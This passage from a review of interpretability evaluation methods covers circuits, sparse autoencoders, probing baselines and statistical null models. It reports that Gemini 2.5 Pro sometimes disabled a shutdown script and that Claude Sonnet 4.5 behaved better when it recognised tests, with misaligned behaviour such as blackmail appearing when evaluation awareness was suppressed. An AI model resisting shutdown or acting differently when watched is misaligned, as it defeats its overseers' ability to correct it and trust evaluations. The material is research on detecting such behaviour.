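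A plausible explanation can fail this test. On Gemma 2 2B, every method that Mueller and colleagues tried for locating the carry scored at chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best method reached 65% at its best layer. Either these models do not carry a one, or they store the carry in a form that the methods could not find. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Any failed search leaves the same doubt, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

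### Necessity, sufficiency and backup pathways

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. A unit can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model writes "inning" whenever at least one of two latents, A and B, is active, and that both are active on a baseball report. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the word. A researcher who tests latents one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although both contribute when nothing is ablated. Only ablating them together shows their role. With 300 latents active on a token, there are 44,850 pairs to try, and this redundancy can involve more than two units.

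Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that claims of necessity and sufficiency hold only for the interventions and contexts tested. An intervention may also succeed through a mechanism that the unaltered model does not use. A later section discusses this problem.

One remedy is to test groups. A circuit is a set of units that, according to an explanation, together carry out a task. Let m measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. Marks and colleagues score a circuit C by

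faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the preference with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M) is the preference of the intact model, and m(∅) is what remains when everything is ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit suffices. They then ablate the circuit itself and compute the same ratio for the rest of the model, which should be 0 if the explanation is complete. In the "inning" example, a circuit with only A in it would score 1 on both measures, and the second of these would reveal the backup.

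Interactions between units may also explain why, in a benchmark of circuit-finding methods by Mueller and colleagues, the method that measured the exact effect of each connection separately did not always find the best circuit. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which could also explain the result. But they suggest that the effects of changing connections one at a time may poorly predict the effect of changing several together.

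### Keeping the autoencoder's error

Interventions on latents raise a problem that interventions on neurons do not, because an autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. It splits the activation h into

h = c + Dz + e

where z lists the latents' values, D is the matrix whose columns are their directions, c is a constant vector and e is the error. Suppose a researcher changes the values from z to z′. The edited activation should be

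h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

which alters the contributions of the edited latents and leaves the rest alone. To delete a single latent i, for instance, one subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation.

Some experiments instead replace the activation with the decoder's output, c + Dz′. Substituting for c gives

c + Dz′ = h + D(z′ − z) − e

so this version makes the intended edit and also deletes the error. Even an "edit" that leaves every latent unchanged moves the activation by −e. The unintended change can easily be larger than the intended one. If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, as those for Claude 3 Sonnet did at the least, the typical length of e is √0.35, or about 0.59, of the activation's typical distance from its mean. One latent among a few hundred usually contributes far less. If the model then gets worse at predicting text about baseball, the researcher cannot tell whether the deleted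 latent or the missing error is to blame.

Xie and Al-Moubayed instead compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. Both lack e, so the damage they share cancels out. But the comparison shows the latent's role in a model that is already damaged, and because later layers are nonlinear, its role in the intact model may differ. Keeping the error avoids this problem, but e may contain further information about the same concept, which the edit leaves in place. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that an edit which keeps the error can still produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. They recommend comparing it with edits that should do nothing and with other edits of the same size.

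### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues keep the errors by treating them as parts of the model alongside the latents. In Pythia-70M, the small open model they studied, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next word should be "does", not "do". For each latent and each error, they estimated how much m would change if that unit took the value it has in the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. A separate run for every unit would take too long, so they multiplied the change in the unit's value by the gradient of m, averaged over ten intermediate points. The units with the largest estimated effects formed the circuit.

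Fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's performance, and ablating just a few of them destroyed it. Explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the latents, because each error counts as one unit even though it is a whole vector, and removing the errors of the main activations severely disrupted the model.

In a harder test of labels from the same paper, the team trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender perfectly predicted profession. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time. The researchers found a circuit of 67 latents behind these answers. They read the passages that activated each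 latent, looked at the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession. When they ablated those 55, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Their judgements, made before any test on the balanced set, had therefore predicted the effect of removing the latents. They could not run the same procedure with neurons because they could make sense of almost none of them.

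The "neurons" in the 2024 study's comparison of circuit sizes were coordinates of a layer's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead used the values inside the layer, at the point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each value separately. On the same verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also improved how they estimated effects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the latents. Smaller circuits are therefore no longer a good argument for autoencoders, at least on this task. Readability may still be one, because Arora and colleagues admit that a fairly complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

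### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the steps by which a model answers a single prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the model's layers of neurons instead of just rebuilding activations. Substituting it for those layers gives a "replacement model". An attribution graph then shows how strongly each active feature in the replacement model contributes to other features and to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, and the original might reach the same answer in another way, so the team checks graphs by changing features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

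In their best-known example, from a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to features for Texas and from there to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a deletion would give, because almost any damage can make a model miss the right answer, but very little would make it answer "Sacramento". *circuit-tracer*, an open tool, lets outsiders make graphs for open models and run the same kind of check.

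Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with large estimated effects, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Then they multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer as their names suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, which could mean that the model doesn't need the group here or that other neurons can do the same job.

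The team chose both the neurons and the factor for each group, so the result shows that a readable chain of steps exists among these neurons, but not that it is the main one. In a further experiment that left less room for choice, they varied a single "say a capital" neuron over a fixed range on 50 such questions, and in most cases this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

### RAVEL

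An intervention that changes the intended answer may also change much else. RAVEL, a dataset by Huang and colleagues, tests for this. Suppose a group of units is thought to encode which country a city is in. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copies the values of those units into runs on prompts about Paris. The model should now answer that Paris is in Japan, but still answer that people in Paris speak French. Ordinary text could hardly separate the two attributes, because Paris is always both in France and French-speaking.

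The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to that of the other city. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

disentanglement = ½ (cause + isolation)

An edit with no effect gets a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1, or 50% overall. Copying everything the model has computed about Tokyo also gets at most about 50%, because a perfect cause score would come with an isolation score near 0. Scores are therefore impressive only to the extent that they exceed 50%.

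On Llama 2 7B, with cities and other entities held out of training, autoencoder latents scored 48.6% and a selection of neurons scored 52.2%. Distributed alignment search, which uses known answers to learn which directions to swap for the desired effect, scored 56.5%. A version also trained to leave other attributes unchanged scored 60.1%. The result for latents is hard to interpret because the edit discarded the autoencoder's reconstruction error, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected the latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, which favours latents that track the attribute over those the model uses. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL that instead learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A later section reports how dictionaries with random parts score on it.

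A low score may also result from how the model works. Country and language were one of the hardest pairs to separate, and all five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs. If the model derives the language from the country, then changing the country should also change the language, and the isolation score penalises an edit that has found the right units.

### Latents, neurons and supervised directions

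Mueller and colleagues removed both flaws in RAVEL's test of latents by keeping the reconstruction error in their edits and using the same training procedure to select which latents, neurons or other units to copy. They used public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope. Here "neurons" are the coordinates of the activation that passes from layer to layer. The table gives the percentage of interventions on Gemma 2 2B that had the predicted result, averaged over layers. Three of the variables come from RAVEL. The fourth is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list, which the model must track, and the fifth is the carried one in an addition problem.

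| Units copied | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 75 | 57 | 62 | 77 | 31 |
| Neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 | 63 | 33 |
| Autoencoder latents | 64 | 49 | 53 | 51 | 32 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 52 | 32 |
| Whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 | 44 | 29 |

On the three RAVEL variables, an edit with no effect would again score about 50, so the latents for country did no better than that on average. The gap between latents and neurons mostly narrows at each method's best layer, where latents score 72 to neurons' 71 for continent and 59 to 58 for language, but 56 to 65 for country. The supervised directions do best on nearly everything. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, since those directions were trained for the variable being tested, and they treat the result as a ceiling for unsupervised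 methods. The comparison with neurons is more damaging to autoencoders, because the coordinates of an activation are available without training a dictionary, and the purpose of a dictionary is to provide better units than these.

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that researchers had already thought of every variable in the benchmark. A dictionary may still help researchers discover variables that nobody had named, as it did for the biography classifier, where they did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem. Defenders who make this reply give up the claim that latents are the best place to intervene on a known concept.

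The benchmark still accepts new methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which one team entered this part of the benchmark. The team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. With the simpler of its two methods, the average score rose from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language, but barely changed for the carried one (53 against 54). Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, because the method may learn to compute the variable itself. They ask for further controls before anyone treats the higher scores as discoveries about the model.

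## The view that features should beat simpler methods at a real task

Mueller and colleagues compared latents with plain neurons, which tests whether a dictionary is worth training. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to the whole field. They judge a method by whether it helps with a task that matters outside interpretability, and they expect it to outperform the simplest tools that could do the same job.

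No one has a list of a model's true features to check a method against. Many tasks do have known answers, though, and proponents of this view argue that a method that finds real structure in a model should help with some of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier work relied on measures such as reconstruction error, which researchers can keep improving without understanding the model any better. They argue that if autoencoders advance understanding, they should improve results on some practical task where success is hard to fake.

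Strong baselines help protect researchers from their own hopes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, describe a pattern in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the two tried hard to find a good alternative. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which extends the argument to research in general. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging its progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It now thinks it learned little from this about whether autoencoders make activations interpretable. It no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks, and wants each project to have a "North Star" (a goal that would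 help make artificial general intelligence safe) and a "proxy task" (something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal). Researchers may first explore freely, aiming for about two weeks, but should then find a task that confirms what they think they have learned.

The team also wants researchers to try the easiest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and didn't need to examine its activations. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

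### Detecting harmful requests

The team's best-known test of autoencoders used a linear probe as the baseline. A linear probe is a classifier that computes w · x + b from an activation x and outputs yes if the result is above a threshold. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, so they need to know in advance what they are looking for.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported the test in 2025. They wanted to detect prompts in which the user asks for something harmful. They expected an ordinary probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompts, because it can use the whole activation. But any set of examples contains accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights can pick up many of them. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on the main concepts, and so would do better on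 new kinds of prompts.

For training, they took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful requests innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words. For the main test, they used other sources, including prompts that look toxic but aren't, and added two jailbreaks and two innocuous transformations that were absent from the training data. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for this test.

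Probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ordinary linear probe, reading layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

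The baseline scored 0.999, so latents could at best have tied it. This makes the test a poor way to show that autoencoders are better, but Smith and colleagues were ready to count even a close result from a genuinely different method as encouraging.

The team offers several explanations for the gap and suspects a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly with 20 latents. Or it may be such a combination, but the dictionary lacks some of the concepts or has learned distorted versions of them. The latents may also represent the accidental differences as cleanly as the real ones, so that limiting the number of latents would not favour the real differences. Only the first explanation would be a fundamental problem for autoencoders, and the experiment does not measure how much each contributes.

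Another measurement shows that the autoencoder is at least partly responsible. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with an autoencoder trained further on chat data. So the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct contains information about harmful intent, and that information matters most for classifying unfamiliar prompts.

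Latents did help the researchers prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the latents contributed to its score even though it beat them.

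Afterwards the team gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless. Besides this test, it cited other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and the rarity of convincing successes. It argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, finding tasks where they beat the baselines should not be so hard.

### The study of 113 datasets

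A single task may happen to suit one method, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. Examples include whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries and reproduced the main results on Llama 3.1 8B.

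To build a probe from latents, they calculated for each latent i the gap

gᵢ = | average of zᵢ on positive examples − average of zᵢ on negative examples |

where zᵢ is the latent's value on the last token of the text. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gaps and fitted a classifier to those. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to small neural networks.

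If one tries many probes and reports whichever does best on the test data, some will win by luck. To avoid this, they imagined someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. This person tries all the baselines, picks the one that does best on separate validation data, and records its test score. Then they repeat the process with latent probes added to the options. The change in test score shows how much the latents help in practice. The researchers call this the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

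With plenty of balanced data, the imagined user chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni's group had expected little benefit with such data and hoped for more in difficult conditions, where the ordinary probe has less to learn from. They reduced the number of training examples from 1,024 to as few as 2, and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding latent probes to the user's options did not bring a meaningful average gain at any setting, although the user chose them for up to 40 datasets.

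In two more conditions, the researchers compared latents directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have misled the user. In one, they flipped up to half the training labels at random. In the other, they tested the probes on altered versions of eight datasets, for example with the text translated or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Latents did not help when labels were flipped, and they often did worse on the altered texts.

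One of the altered datasets revealed a weakness that a latent's label didn't mention. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text, and a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. A more accurate label would have specified the language.

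### How early gains disappeared

Several of the study's other results also favoured autoencoders at first. Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for latents over linear probes on one dataset when the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, and the share of datasets on which latents beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. When they let it combine information from all the tokens, the latents' share fell to 8.7%.

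A latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated human from AI-written texts in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. This led the team to notice that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. At first they thought only latents could reveal such a flaw in the data. Then they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation.

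A dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave a more mixed result. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official labels did look ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. Human judges had disagreed with 13% in a similar check when the dataset was new, so some of the mistakes may be the models'. Logistic regression could also find the suspicious sentences. But when tested only on sentences whose labels the models had rejected, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression. This is hard to reconcile with the poor results for randomly flipped labels. One possibility is that random mistakes partly cancel out in training, while real labelling mistakes follow patterns that a probe can learn. A single latent would have little chance to copy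 those patterns because it is learned without labels.

Subhash and Josh still see some advantage for latents in this kind of work. Ready-made labels made the flaws much easier to spot, and the baseline shows only what the probe responds to most, so it could miss a flaw that the probe responds to less strongly. They suggest that a test of how much people can find out in a short time might favour autoencoders.

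Simple methods have done well at other tasks too. In the auditing game of 2025, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked others to discover it. Semantic search, which looks up training documents by meaning, turned out to be a good baseline in this game, where latents had seemed valuable. Google DeepMind notes that the players had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, and doubts that a real case would be so convenient. Deleting gendered words from the texts also works well for stopping the previous section's biography classifier from relying on gender. Prompting beat latents at steering in AxBench, a benchmark discussed in a later section.

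Google DeepMind cites an exception, a study in which latents detected personal data better than the alternatives, though they did worse on English-only text. Goodfire, a company that worked on this application, argues that earlier evaluations may have underestimated latents because they mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This criticism does not fit the 113-dataset study well, because that study included corrupted labels and altered texts, but artificial corruption may not closely resemble the problems in a company's data.

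### What losing to a probe shows

The results above are evidence about usefulness. Marks, who led the biography study, argued in an exchange under DeepMind's post that they are very little evidence about whether latents match real features. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. On this account, DeepMind tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which might have been true but isn't a claim about autoencoders.

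A probe limited to a few latents can do much worse than an ordinary probe, even if every latent is correct. Suppose the right answer depends on the sum of m independent features with equal variance, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each. The sum of k of these latents has a correlation of √(k/m) with the full sum, which is only about 0.45 when m is 100 and k is 20. An ordinary probe can do better because it can use all 100 features.

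A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh noted that the study used the same layer for every dataset. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at some other layer, even a perfect dictionary for the chosen layer won't contain it, while an ordinary probe can still combine many loosely related features into an answer. The reply acknowledged that this favours the probes somewhat, but expressed doubt that it made much difference.

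These arguments work well against the results for probes with few latents, but they do not explain DeepMind's result for reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept. A perfect dictionary would have lost nothing. This autoencoder seems to have discarded something relevant, which is evidence that its dictionary is incomplete but not that the latents it did learn are wrong.

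In the exchange, one of the DeepMind researchers accepted that the probing test alone should not change anyone's mind much, but still counted it against autoencoders. People want to detect harmful intent, so if the dictionary has no feature for it, that is a practical failure, whether the training was bad or the model has no such concept.

Marks then distinguished two lessons that people might draw when a simple baseline does well. The first is that the task was easier than it seemed, so the earlier success of autoencoders is weaker evidence for them. The second is that fewer tasks need interpretability than people thought, which lowers the value of the whole field. The success of semantic search in the auditing game mostly supports the second lesson, since semantic search does not use the model's internals. When researchers find a flaw in a dataset by studying what a linear probe responds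 to, they are arguably still doing interpretability, so the credit goes to probes instead of autoencoders. But Marks counts a probe that someone uses only as a classifier, without looking at its direction, as a method from outside interpretability, so its success over autoencoders should concern the whole field.

In this view, a better test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on, as the biography study did. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, with a language model instead of a person. The model ranked eight latents by relevance, based on their labels, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets with altered texts, much less than the probes had lost when the texts changed.

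Marks still sees promise in the biography method, even though deleting words worked. That result shows the task was easier than it looked and makes it less certain that the method would work on harder ones. But the method doesn't need labelled examples that separate gender from profession, which almost all other techniques require. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where such examples are hard to get, such as when telling whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person wants to hear. Another participant doubted that this situation would arise in practice, because developers could put the same effort into creating the examples.

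### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results and develop the previous section's idea that dictionaries are for discovery. They say that in every task where autoencoders lost, the researcher named a concept at the start and used the method to detect, strengthen or remove it. Where autoencoders have done well, the researcher was using them to find the concept. Someone who wants to know whether a text mentions dogs can label examples and train a probe, but someone who wants to know what makes people click on headlines doesn't yet know which concept to label.

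Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts, pick the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older ways of finding topics and phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

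An unreliable latent is less of a problem when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is used as a detector, where every headline it misses is an error. Once a researcher has the hypothesis, someone can mark every headline for the concept directly and check whether the marked ones get more clicks. This check doesn't use the latent, so it doesn't matter if the latent missed half the relevant headlines.

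Peng and colleagues drew the distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones after the results were in, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it. Finding a flaw in a dataset and finding a hidden objective are both discovery, and simple methods did well at both. The distinction explains why autoencoders lose at detection but doesn't guarantee that they win at discovery, where they need to be compared with baselines just as much. The hypothesis method was compared with baselines, which makes it better support for the position than examples in which latents revealed something interesting and nobody tried another method. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders may yet prove useful for known concepts, and that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could reasonably remain unpersuaded.

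Google DeepMind mostly agrees about the facts. It also calls autoencoders powerful for unsupervised discovery, and it recommends building a dataset whenever researchers know what they want to study. It doubts only that discovery justifies the amount of work the field has put into autoencoders.

### Objections to the pragmatic standard

Other critics object to judging interpretability by its immediate uses. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which also appeared in December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao compares practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold, but nobody can predict when it will fail. If a technique works on today's models for reasons no one understands, there is little assurance that it will work on very different future models.

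Gao agrees that research needs measurable progress, but thinks interpretability researchers can develop their own measures. One would be to write explanations of when features are active, use them to simulate the activations, put the simulated values into the model, and see whether the model performs as well as before. This combines the simulation test with intervention and is much harder to pass than either alone. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time.

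Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as a sign of progress. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. OpenAI's recent circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, these circuits come from new models that the researchers trained to have few connections, and Gao only guesses that the approach will extend to existing models.

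Google DeepMind would judge this work like any other, by what it achieves on tasks. A commenter on Gao's post doubted that complete understanding is possible, because a model contains more detail than a person can take in and some parts can compensate when a researcher removes others. The commenter also asked how aiming only to answer particular questions more reliably would differ from the pragmatic approach.

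*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the case for basic science. In 1600, Venetian glassmakers made useful spectacles, and Galileo's telescope first impressed the city's senate because it could show distant ships, but there was no practical reason to point it at Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo's interest was hardly idle, since he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected story is less of a challenge to DeepMind, whose team also values curiosity but wants it to face a test at some point. Bau and the team differ mainly over how soon that test should come. Two weeks would be short by the standards of most of the history of science, and the team admits that its members disagree about how much undirected research there should be.

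*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that interpretability methods have drawbacks that simpler baselines don't, yet have to compete with them on results. Over time, it warns, the projects that survive will be those that improved a score, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model better.

The Google DeepMind team considers baselines crucial when a project proposes a method, but a correct and non-trivial prediction can be enough when a project aims to explain something. This standard is less strict than its critics sometimes suggest. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful ones. The standard is close to the view that explanations should predict the effects of interventions, but it also requires the prediction to be about behaviour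 anyone can observe. The team prefers evidence that a steering vector increased how often a model blackmailed people to a claim that a latent with a suitable label was "causally meaningful".

### Evidence from inside the model in a safety audit

Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector from prompts related to evaluation and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases.

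Methods were judged here by whether they changed what the model did. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did not beat it, although the team would once have expected them to help with such an abstract concept. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for trying simple methods first. Lindsey's team works somewhat differently from what DeepMind recommends. It explores a model without a fixed task and uses objective tests mainly at the end, partly because a target can mislead researchers. Several vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it blackmail anyone, so researchers could not tell what a vector had changed just from the model's silence about tests.

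The 8% figure may also be confounded. A vector made from prompts about evaluation might also contain something related to misconduct, and subtracting it could then cause bad behaviour that the model would never show in ordinary use. DeepMind does not think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but says anyone using the method needs to check for it.

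## The view that explanations should be tested as statistical hypotheses

The tests described so far all produce a number, such as a detection score, the effect of an ablation or the accuracy of a classifier. Some researchers argue that this number supports an explanation only if we know what it would be if the explanation were false. They treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, like the estimated effect of a drug. They argue that anyone who proposes one should name the alternative it must outperform, report how often the method produces false positives, and show that the method works on cases with known answers.

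### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found places in the fish's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. They had tested each place separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

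*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system they know has no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. In the paper's example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and compared its activations with each sentence's sentiment. Some correlations had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing.

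Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random layers scramble a sentence but preserve some information about which words were in it, and the sentiment can be inferred from those words. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the probe as evidence that the network has learned to compute sentiment.

The paper's remedy is to repeat the analysis on null models, which are versions of the network that lack the mechanism in question. If T is the score on the real network and B is the number of null models, then

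p = (1 + number of null models that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the null models, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With twenty null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so twenty are enough to reach 0.05.

Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random networks used as null models. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better than the null models only in the middle layers. Another test used probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers did significantly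 better than that. The trained layers therefore add something, but much of what the probe finds is already in the input embeddings.

Each kind of null model rules out a different alternative. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, while randomising only the layers tests whether they add anything to the embeddings. The next section covers the results of applying random controls to sparse autoencoders.

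### Explanations as estimates

Beating a random network is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Its fuller proposal is that researchers specify a set of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = E_q [ D(a(q), e(q)) ]

where a(q) is the network's actual answer to question q, e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures how far apart they are. The questions may concern ordinary inputs or interventions. The accuracy score from causal abstraction is a special case, equal to 1 − L(e) when every question is an interchange intervention and every error counts as 0 or 1.

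Treating explanations as statistical hypotheses makes it easier to see why one has failed. There may be too little data, or even the best admissible explanation may fit badly. The researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about, as with the sentiment probe. The paper focuses most on non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

The earlier "inning" example, in which either latent A or latent B is enough to produce the word, shows how this can happen. If both are active on baseball texts and inactive on all others, a test that only ablates what an explanation leaves out cannot separate "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B". Preferring the smallest explanation wrongly eliminates "A and B", the correct one, and leaves a tie between the others. Separating the explanations requires a new intervention rather than more texts of the same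 kind. If we switch on A in a text about cooking, the model writes "inning", which "B alone" fails to predict. Switching on B eliminates "A alone" in the same way.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that ties for the best score. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. It shares much of the pragmatic outlook described in the previous section, but points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it has no null model and no measure of uncertainty.

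### Testing thousands of latents

Sparse autoencoders make the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study acute, because a dictionary contains so many latents to test. Suppose a researcher tests 32,000 latents for a link with sentiment and accepts every p-value below 0.05. If 100 latents really are linked and the test detects 80 of them, about 1,595 of the other 31,900 will also pass by chance. The researcher then has 1,675 discoveries, of which fewer than 5% are real. Many of the false ones may look convincing, because someone who expects a latent to concern sentiment can easily find that theme in its top passages.

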